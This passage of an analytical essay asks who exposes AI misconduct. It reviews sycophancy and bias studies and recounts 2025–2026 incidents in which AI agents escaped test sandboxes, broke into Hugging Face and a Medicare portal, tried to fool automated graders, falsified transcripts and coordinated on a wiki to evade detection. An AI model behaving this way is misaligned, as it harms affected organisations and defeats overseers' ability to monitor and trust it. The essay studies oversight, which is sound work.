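*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the critics. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then chose either straight away or after talking to a chatbot.

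The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, bringing the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

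Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning. It had no significant effect on choices compared with no chat. Participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that was only weakly significant. All 54 other models, from eight companies, supported users' leanings more than they opposed them, but this tendency has not increased significantly since 2024.

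A simple formula shows how advice can be both sycophantic and useful. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate *t*, the user believes *x*, and the assistant reports

*t* + *k*(*x* − *t*),

where *k* is 0 for an honest assistant and 1 for one that merely agrees. Say the evidence puts some risk at 30 per cent and *k* is 0.5. A user who believes 60 per cent hears 45, and a user who believes 10 per cent hears 20. Both answers lean towards the user, but both are closer to the truth than what the user believed before. As *k* approaches 1, the users learn nothing, which roughly matches the result for the more sycophantic chatbot.

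The findings on what users want are also compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one that wasn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of sycophancy with a larger one. People may like some flattery and dislike too much. The topics also matter, because people probably want more support when asking about a quarrel with a friend than when choosing an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where a user's identity or self-image is at stake.

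Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested demand for flattery on personal matters. They let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. This supports the view that competition will keep assistants somewhat sycophantic. But the other 45 per cent chose an assistant that didn't take their side, which seems like enough customers for at least one company.

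### Flattering a user and reassuring the public

Sycophancy follows each user's opinion, whereas pacification pushes everyone towards the same one. Suppose the risk in the example above is that AI will escape human control. The sycophantic assistant tells the worried user 45 per cent, which is higher than the evidence supports. An assistant built to reassure might take 20 points off the true figure and tell both users 10 per cent. If much of the public were worried about AI, sycophancy would sustain that worry. Sycophancy would help a campaign of reassurance mainly among people who already wanted to believe things were fine.

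So the sycophancy studies provide little direct evidence that chatbots calm people about AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, come closer by testing whether models favour AI itself. When they changed only a job's title to an AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent. The models also often put AI first when recommending investments, careers, fields of study and business ideas. This bias favours AI whoever is asking. But a model could be optimistic about the AI industry and still express grave doubts about AI's safety.

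Theory suggests that personalisation can help users, even though a company that knows its users can flatter them more effectively. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a model, self-interested providers that tailor their assistants to each user serve every user about as well as a perfectly aligned assistant would. If each provider must offer the same assistant to everyone, the market can settle into a state where the assistants tell users nothing useful. The result for tailored assistants depends on a condition about the providers' aims, and in the earlier model by Collina and colleagues, competition does not protect users against a bias that all providers share.

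### How chatbots treat their own makers

Competition should be better at countering a company's wish to hide its own scandals, as Gentzkow and Shapiro argued about newspaper owners. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether chatbots protect their makers in this way. The study asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable the answers were.

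Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favoured their own maker over others. On a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (complete loyalty), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such bias. The newest models from the first four companies were the least biased, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at detecting tests.

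Finke and Casper point out that users could not detect this bias in normal conversation, and they suggest that journalists use systems from more than one company or none. Using several companies' systems should help against a model's bias towards its own maker, but not against a shared bias in favour of the whole industry. The test could not have detected a shared bias, because models equally lenient towards all seven companies would score zero.

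Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another company. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

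Another of their tests bears on whether one company's AI would report another's faults fairly. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two sets. Such a bias might make an AI quicker to criticise a competitor, but it would also give people a reason to dismiss the criticism. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

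Companies can also add instructions or filters to a product without changing the underlying model. *Relative Bias* (2025) reports that the Meta AI chatbot answered questions about Meta differently from other models, while Llama 4, the open version of the same model, did not. This may be why Finke and Casper, who tested models rather than finished chatbots, found nothing unusual at Meta. They also cite xAI's head of engineering, who admitted that Grok had instructions to avoid sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

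### What a firm gains by exposing a rival

Even if a company would rather be honest with its own users, it may not want to expose a competitor. Suppose two firms each have half the market, and their profits are proportional to their sales. One can prove that the other's product misleads people. Publishing the proof would move 20 points of market share to the exposer, giving it 70 per cent, but it would also shrink the whole market by a fraction *x* as some customers lost faith in AI. Exposure pays if

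0.7(1 − *x*) > 0.5,

which means that *x* must be less than about 29 per cent. The shrinkage is relative to what the market would otherwise have been, so rapid growth doesn't change the answer.

If the exposer's product has the same fault, and customers find out, they have no reason to switch. The exposer then keeps half of a smaller market, so exposure never pays. If it merely suspects that its product has the fault, with probability *r*, the condition becomes

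(0.7 − 0.2*r*)(1 − *x*) > 0.5.

The table shows this case and some other variations.

| Situation | Exposure pays if the market shrinks by less than |
|---|---|
| Two equal firms, exposer's product is sound | 29% |
| Exposer's product has a 50% chance of the same fault | 17% |
| Exposer's product certainly has the same fault | Never |
| Exposer owns 27% of its rival | 19% |
| Five equal firms, departing customers split among the other four | 9% |
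| Small firm with 5% of the market gains 5 points | 50% |

In the row with five firms, the exposed firm loses two-fifths of its customers, as in the original example, but the firm that exposed it wins only a quarter of those who leave. More competition can therefore weaken each firm's motive to expose another, although it also adds firms that could do so. A small challenger has the strongest motive because it has few sales to lose and many to gain.

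When a company exposes a fault in AI systems, how much the market shrinks depends on the fault. Proof that one company's update made its system flatter people too much would hardly affect demand for AI in general. Proof that developers can't tell whether their systems are deceiving them could frighten customers away from all AI systems, and might lead to laws that raise every developer's costs. The company that revealed this would probably struggle to show that its own system was safer. A company can still profit from exposing a shared fault if it knows how to fix it, since it can repair its own product first and then advertise the difference.

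AI companies do attack each other. Musk, who founded xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose as a non-profit. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. Neither accusation was about AI products misleading the public, and neither gave customers much reason to stop using AI. Finke and Casper asked DeepSeek's newest model whether the data allegation justified more regulation of DeepSeek. The answer was no. It described the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. A company can expect this kind of reply when its own record is similar to that of the rival it accuses.

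Financial ties further weaken the motive to tell users the truth. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while building competing models. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI. In November it announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy computing power from Microsoft. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when customers move between them and loses whenever the market shrinks. A chip supplier that sells to both is in much the same position. A company that depends on such investors or suppliers has a reason not to alarm them, even if they don't control what it publishes.

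The leading developers also work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025. Such cooperation lets a company warn a rival privately, so the rival can fix a fault without scaring customers. But if the rival ignores the warning, the company still has to decide whether going public is worth the lost sales.

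## Who brought AI misconduct to light in 2025 and 2026

Rival firms have rarely had to decide whether to expose AI misconduct, because somebody else usually found it first. No rival company or rival AI system started the exposure in any of the eight cases described here. Five of the cases involve AI agents that entered or used other people's computer systems without permission. The other three involve attempts to influence people, which makes them closer to pacification.

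### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible.

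OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The agents had escaped from their isolated environment. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the timeline it presented at a security conference in August is less flattering. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team noticed agents attacking the company's own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled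 them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers.

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. One team in a large organisation can therefore notice a problem without the people who could act on it finding out.

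AI systems helped investigate the attack, but only as tools. Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face didn't yet know that the agents it was investigating were OpenAI's, so this didn't test whether one company's AI would report another's.

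OpenAI then let in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The researchers took no payment, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

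### Break-ins that the victims missed

Australia's government did not notice when an OpenAI agent entered one of its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. It took 97 days for the public to find out:

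- OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 29 days later, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after another 14 days.

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the government, and most of the delay after 12 August was its own choice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

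OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past incidents that followed the revelations about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). This supports the exposure argument in a way that simple models leave out, because one exposure can prompt a search that uncovers others.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Google confirmed intrusions by its Gemini models after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta had also disclosed similar incidents by 24 September, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Within ten weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, four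 leading developers had admitted that their agents had accessed outside systems. None of the four campaigned on the issue, which isn't surprising since they shared the fault.

### Messages on a German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. From May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, exchanging answers to tests and ways to avoid detection. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. Seetharaman and Satter reported this for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Their sources included Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, researchers who had found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity.

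About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Nolan adds that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, so a regulator may know about misconduct before the public does. In the United States, where no law required disclosure, Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether there had been other cases like the Hugging Face incident.

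Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would disclose such behaviour, along with six reports on incidents from the previous six months.

AI also helped to find more sites. Within hours of the Reuters report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Nobody has independently confirmed much of this, and most of the sites have no known link to a particular company. The search is still the clearest real example of an AI system uncovering the activity of other AI systems, although a person chose the task and people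 had already found the pattern it looked for.

### Covert persuasion and altered instructions

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI could persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI to run accounts that posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, they claimed that the comments were several times more persuasive than those of ordinary users.

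The draft also said that forum users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit said later that it had detected many of the fake accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them about it in March. The moderators informed the public on 26 April. If the researchers had wanted to keep the experiment secret, the remaining accounts might have kept arguing. People designed and ran this experiment, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems would choose to do, but it is good evidence that AI persuasion can be hard to notice, even for people who analyse arguments for fun.

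The changes to xAI's chatbot Grok were much easier to notice. In February 2025, users who looked at its instructions found an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users noticed within hours, and the next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised to publish them from then on.

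Grok's users had everything the exposure chain requires. They could copy the instructions or the strange answers, others could repeat the test, and X gave them a large audience. But the changes to Grok were crude. If a company had trained the same preference into the model, users would have found no instructions to copy, and if the bias had appeared only in relevant conversations, it would not have stood out as it did in discussions of baseball.

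### Eight cases compared

The table gives the time from the start of the misconduct to the first public report. The first report of the Hugging Face attack did not yet name OpenAI.

| Case | First to notice | Who made it public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 7 days |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare, June 2026 | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
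| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, from May 2026 | The site's moderator | Outside researchers and Reuters | 3–4 months |
| Claude break-ins, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 3–4 months |
| Gemini break-ins | Unclear | *Wall Street Journal* | Unclear |
| AI persuasion on Reddit, from November 2024 | Moderators, once the researchers told them | Moderators | 5–6 months |
| Grok's source instruction, February 2025 | Users | Users | Days |
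| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Users | Users | Hours |

Users exposed two of the eight cases, and the owners or moderators of an affected site exposed two more. Journalists were involved in another two, and a government and a developer revealed one each. The fastest exposures came from people who saw something strange in a product or on a server they used every day. The Reddit experiment, in which the people affected saw only plausible comments, took the longest to expose.

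Rivals commented after the news was out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked Grok on X during the May episode. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the wiki case in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*, but presented it as a sign of where AI in general is heading rather than as a failing of one competitor.

The absence of rivals among the first exposers in these eight cases is weak evidence that rivals never expose each other. If the cases were independent and drawn at random, rivals could be the first to expose as many as 31 per cent of all cases and still have a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of eight, since 0.69^8 is about 0.05. But the cases are neither independent nor random. Three concern one company and two concern another, and the table would not include a rival that warned a competitor privately.

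Rivals could not test some of the systems involved because OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack or the one that entered the Medicare portal. But the pages on DseWiki were public for months, and any AI company could have searched for them before two researchers did.

### Firms that tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, though they were less likely than OpenAI's models to make up an answer.

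Anthropic's tests also found sycophancy in models from both companies. The companies had agreed beforehand to publish their findings, so this shared fault became public even though neither could expect to win many customers from the other by revealing it. The finding mostly confirmed what the public already knew, since OpenAI had withdrawn its overly flattering GPT-4o update four months earlier.

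An exercise like this can reveal how a model behaves in conversations that the tester thinks to try. It would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model whose agents worked together for days. Both companies must also agree to it, at least if they are to relax their safeguards, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

A third party can avoid some of these problems. The Decoder describes a May 2026 METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or hiding what they had done. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR and three other evaluators would get deeper access to OpenAI's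 internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

### Agents that objected

In one experiment, AI agents reported each other without anyone asking them to. Clark describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems and forbade them to cheat. They had solved 37 when one agent discovered how to trick the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the group had used the trick to get credit for the other 34. Nine agents used it readily, and five did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused and warned others, filed bug reports or protested on the group's message board. The remaining 62 never noticed the trick.

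Nobody monitored the channel that received the bug reports, so the cheating continued. The objectors completed the first three steps of the exposure chain but failed at the fourth.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved very differently from DeepMind's. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the attackers' message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Many of them had an impossible task and a strong incentive to cheat, whereas DeepMind's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a place to complain. These circumstances might explain the difference in behaviour, or the models themselves might differ. In either case, developers who want AI systems to report misconduct should give them somewhere to report it and have a person read the reports.

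### What the record leaves out

OpenAI could find the Medicare breach weeks later because it had kept records of what its agents did. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI analysis of about 50 petabytes of such records, according to Information Age. A company could search its chatbots' conversations in the same way, but the results would be harder to interpret. A login with stolen credentials is clearly unauthorised, but judging whether a reassuring answer about AI was misleading requires knowing what the evidence showed at the time. The AI doing the search may also share the chatbot's bias.

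Even logs of intrusions are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The changes were small and, in the cases they saw, were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A system trying to deceive people could use the same techniques.

Victims of an intrusion also have a motive to investigate once they notice something, whereas someone who believes a false reassurance sees nothing to report. Suppose there were 100 intrusions and 100 persuasion campaigns, and 50 of the intrusions but only 5 of the campaigns were discovered. Persuasion would then make up about a tenth of the known cases, even though it made up half of all cases.

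Many of the known break-ins became public only recently or are still not public. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by October 2026. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over what he called a loss of control, and Inc. Russia reports that the case cites at least 80 incidents. Prosecutors say most of the intrusions in OpenAI's notifications had not been publicised before. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

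The table probably also understates how long deceptions take to surface. A list made in 2026 can't include one that began in 2025 and takes three years to surface, but it almost certainly includes any that users noticed within hours.

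## What corporate fraud and bought media show about exposure

Corporate fraud and political bribery have a longer record than AI misconduct, and researchers have used that record to estimate who exposes secrets and how often nobody does. Their results give a base rate, which is a starting estimate from similar past cases.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped weak cases, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. Almost none of the companies admitted wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have been negligence rather than fraud.

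"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" draws on about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the exposure, which was not always the person who became famous for it. For Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

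| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
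| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Competitors exposed at most one fraud in twenty, even if every case in their row is credited to them. If rival AI firms expose 4.6 per cent of AI misconduct, there is a 69 per cent chance that they would expose none of eight cases. Their absence from the eight AI cases of 2025 and 2026 is therefore about what we would expect from the fraud record. But competitors can't inspect each other's accounts, whereas an AI company can question a rival's public product as often as it likes.

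Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so unlike a rival firm, they could gain from exposing a fault that all AI products share. However, it is uncertain how many frauds short sellers exposed. They openly exposed only 5 of the frauds, and Dyck and colleagues credited them with 17 more because bets against the company had risen unusually in the months before the exposure.

### What moved them to act

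Employees usually had the best access to the facts and often suffered badly for revealing them. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. More than a third of the employees stayed anonymous. Some wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud, and some were suing their employer for wrongful dismissal.

Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law lets people who report a fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Three of these employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

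A smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, so these rewards did not produce many bad accusations. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to reward AI systems that report each other, although these informers were paid only if the government recovered money.

Job protection appears to have helped less than money. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers more protection against dismissal, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a protected job does little for someone whose colleagues shun them, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt. Employees of AI companies might face similar risks.

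Journalists were the main group whose careers benefited. Within a year, 18 per cent of those who exposed a fraud had been promoted and none had been demoted. Among colleagues in similar posts, 10 per cent had been promoted and 12 per cent demoted. Journalists had the most to gain from exposing large frauds at famous companies, which may explain why their share nearly doubles in the weighted column. Four publications, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, *Business Week* and *Fortune*, accounted for 15 of the 17 cases that newspapers and magazines broke. It may take a rich and respected outlet to withstand pressure from a large company. Before *Fortune* published its first critical article on Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York to try to convince the editors that the reporter was wrong.

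Auditors had access to the books and a professional duty to check them, but little incentive to report fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. The auditors who exposed fraud also did not win significantly more new clients. Managers chose the auditors until Sarbanes–Oxley gave that choice to independent directors. Auditors' share of exposures then rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Several other reforms took effect at about the same time, so it is unclear which caused the rise.

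### Estimating how much fraud stays hidden

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many went undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. After the scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books thoroughly. These clients also attracted more suspicion than other companies did, as journalists and short sellers searched them for the next Enron.

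Suppose that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it. The share of fraud that comes out under normal scrutiny is then

*d* = (share of other companies caught) / (share of former Andersen clients caught).

The calculation counts only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scandal could not have deterred anyone from starting it. The paper's totals imply that 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) were caught misreporting their accounts, compared with 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.34, so about a third of the misreporting at companies under ordinary scrutiny came to light.

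| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Misreported accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45. It combines the first two rows, because the extra scrutiny was most likely to uncover accounting problems. In an average year, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing securities fraud, whether or not it came out.

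The estimate could be too high or too low. If the extra scrutiny found only 60 per cent of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be about 20 per cent. If those clients had committed 1.5 times as much fraud as other companies, the rate would be about 50 per cent. The paper gives some evidence against this second possibility, since Andersen's clients looked no worse than others on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk in 1998–2000.

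Much of the fraud at other companies probably stayed hidden. If the scrutiny had only brought forward exposures that would have happened anyway, other companies should have had more exposures than the former Andersen clients over the next few years, as they caught up. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in 2004–2006.

A detection rate of one-third is far below the 86 per cent in the opening example of five independent exposers. Large companies faced ten kinds of outside watchdog as well as their own managers and directors. If all eleven groups had acted independently and had the same chance of exposing a given fraud, a chance of less than 4 per cent each would have been enough to produce the one-third rate.

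The Andersen case also suggests that suspicion can roughly triple what watchdogs find. OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this. Pacification would keep suspicion low, so watchdogs would find less.

### What it costs to silence the press

A government that wants to hide a story may have to pay many outlets at once. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, each additional independent outlet makes this more expensive, because an outlet that refused the money when all the others took it could be the only one to publish the story.

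Suppose that *n* outlets know about a scandal, and that the story is worth *a* in extra revenue to an outlet that publishes it alone. If the government has already bribed all the others, the last outlet will refuse anything less than *a*. Every outlet can make the same demand, so the government must pay *na* in total. Bribes may also be hard to deliver secretly. If it costs the government τ dollars to give an outlet a benefit worth one dollar, silencing them all costs

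*n* τ *a*.

The government buys silence only if keeping its secret is worth more to it than the total cost of paying off the outlets. For example, if τ is 1 and the story is worth $2 million to whoever publishes it alone, silencing ten outlets costs $20 million. If one person owns all ten, it costs $2 million, since no competitor is left to take the story. τ is very high for an outlet that the government can hardly pay at all, such as a foreign broadcaster.

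The model helps explain why newspapers may be better at exposing manipulation than rival AI firms. A newspaper that reveals a scandal attracts readers without making people give up newspapers. But the model assumes that the outlets already have the story and can support it, and a deceiver doesn't have to pay outlets that have noticed nothing.

### Peru under Montesinos

In Peru during the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief of President Alberto Fujimori, ran the country in Fujimori's name and bribed judges, politicians and the media. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, compared the bribes to find out which of these checks on the government was strongest. A television owner received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician, and Montesinos paid one channel five times as much as he paid all the opposition politicians together.

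McMillan and Zoido conclude that the news media were the strongest check, because Montesinos paid the most to control them. The bribes support this, but less firmly than a ratio of 100 suggests. A bribe is only a lower bound on what the buyer thought a person's cooperation was worth, so a judge who accepted little may still have been worth a great deal to him. In a passage from the paper in *Monetizing Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido acknowledge that the politicians' bribes were several times their official income, but that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a rich television owner.

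Montesinos also needed to bribe a larger share of television channels than of politicians. A government can pass a law with a bare majority, so it can play politicians off against each other and buy the cheapest votes, but any channel it leaves out could broadcast the story. General Elesván Bello told a meeting of officers and television executives in 1999, "If we do not control the television, we do not do anything."

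Montesinos used the law as well as money. In 1997 the government took away the Peruvian citizenship of Baruch Ivcher, whose channel had reported on abuses by the security services. Foreigners could not own television stations, and a court gave control of the channel to shareholders friendlier to the government. Control of the courts, which Montesinos had bought cheaply, made it easier to control television. The same could happen with AI if a developer's influence over one watchdog helped it weaken another.

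Canal N, a small cable news channel, stayed independent. On 14 September 2000 it broadcast a video of Montesinos handing cash to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman who had agreed to change sides. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and by the end of November he had lost the presidency.

The channel's role supports the claim that one free outlet can be enough, even if its audience is small. But Canal N had been on the air for more than a year, and several independent newspapers had reported on the government's abuses for much longer. The evidence changed in September, when opposition politicians released a video they had obtained, which Montesinos had recorded himself. Anyone could understand it, and he could not plausibly call it a rumour.

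Montesinos also made the people he bribed sign contracts, according to McMillan and Zoido. No court enforces a bribe, but written or filmed proof gave him a hold over anyone who might betray him. These records also helped to destroy the conspiracy.

### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

The people who took part in these deceptions knew the truth, and many others in the companies knew or could find out. Employees and the companies themselves revealed 90 of the 216 frauds. If those 90 would otherwise have stayed hidden, the detection rate of 33 per cent would fall to about 19 per cent for a deception that no insider could report. This rough estimate may be too low, because outsiders might have found some of the 90 later, or too high, because employees may have secretly helped some of the journalists and analysts who got the credit.

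Frauds and bribes also leave evidence. The accounts of a fraudulent company contradict its real business, and Montesinos's payments went to people who could later testify. A deceptive AI system might leave similar traces if it bought influence or edited its logs. Unplanned reassurance would leave no payment or false entry to find.

Journalists, short sellers and industry regulators could usually check a company's statements against information the company did not control. Canal N could see what the video showed without relying on Montesinos. Newsrooms that use AI for research, or depend on AI companies for money, may find it harder to keep that independence.

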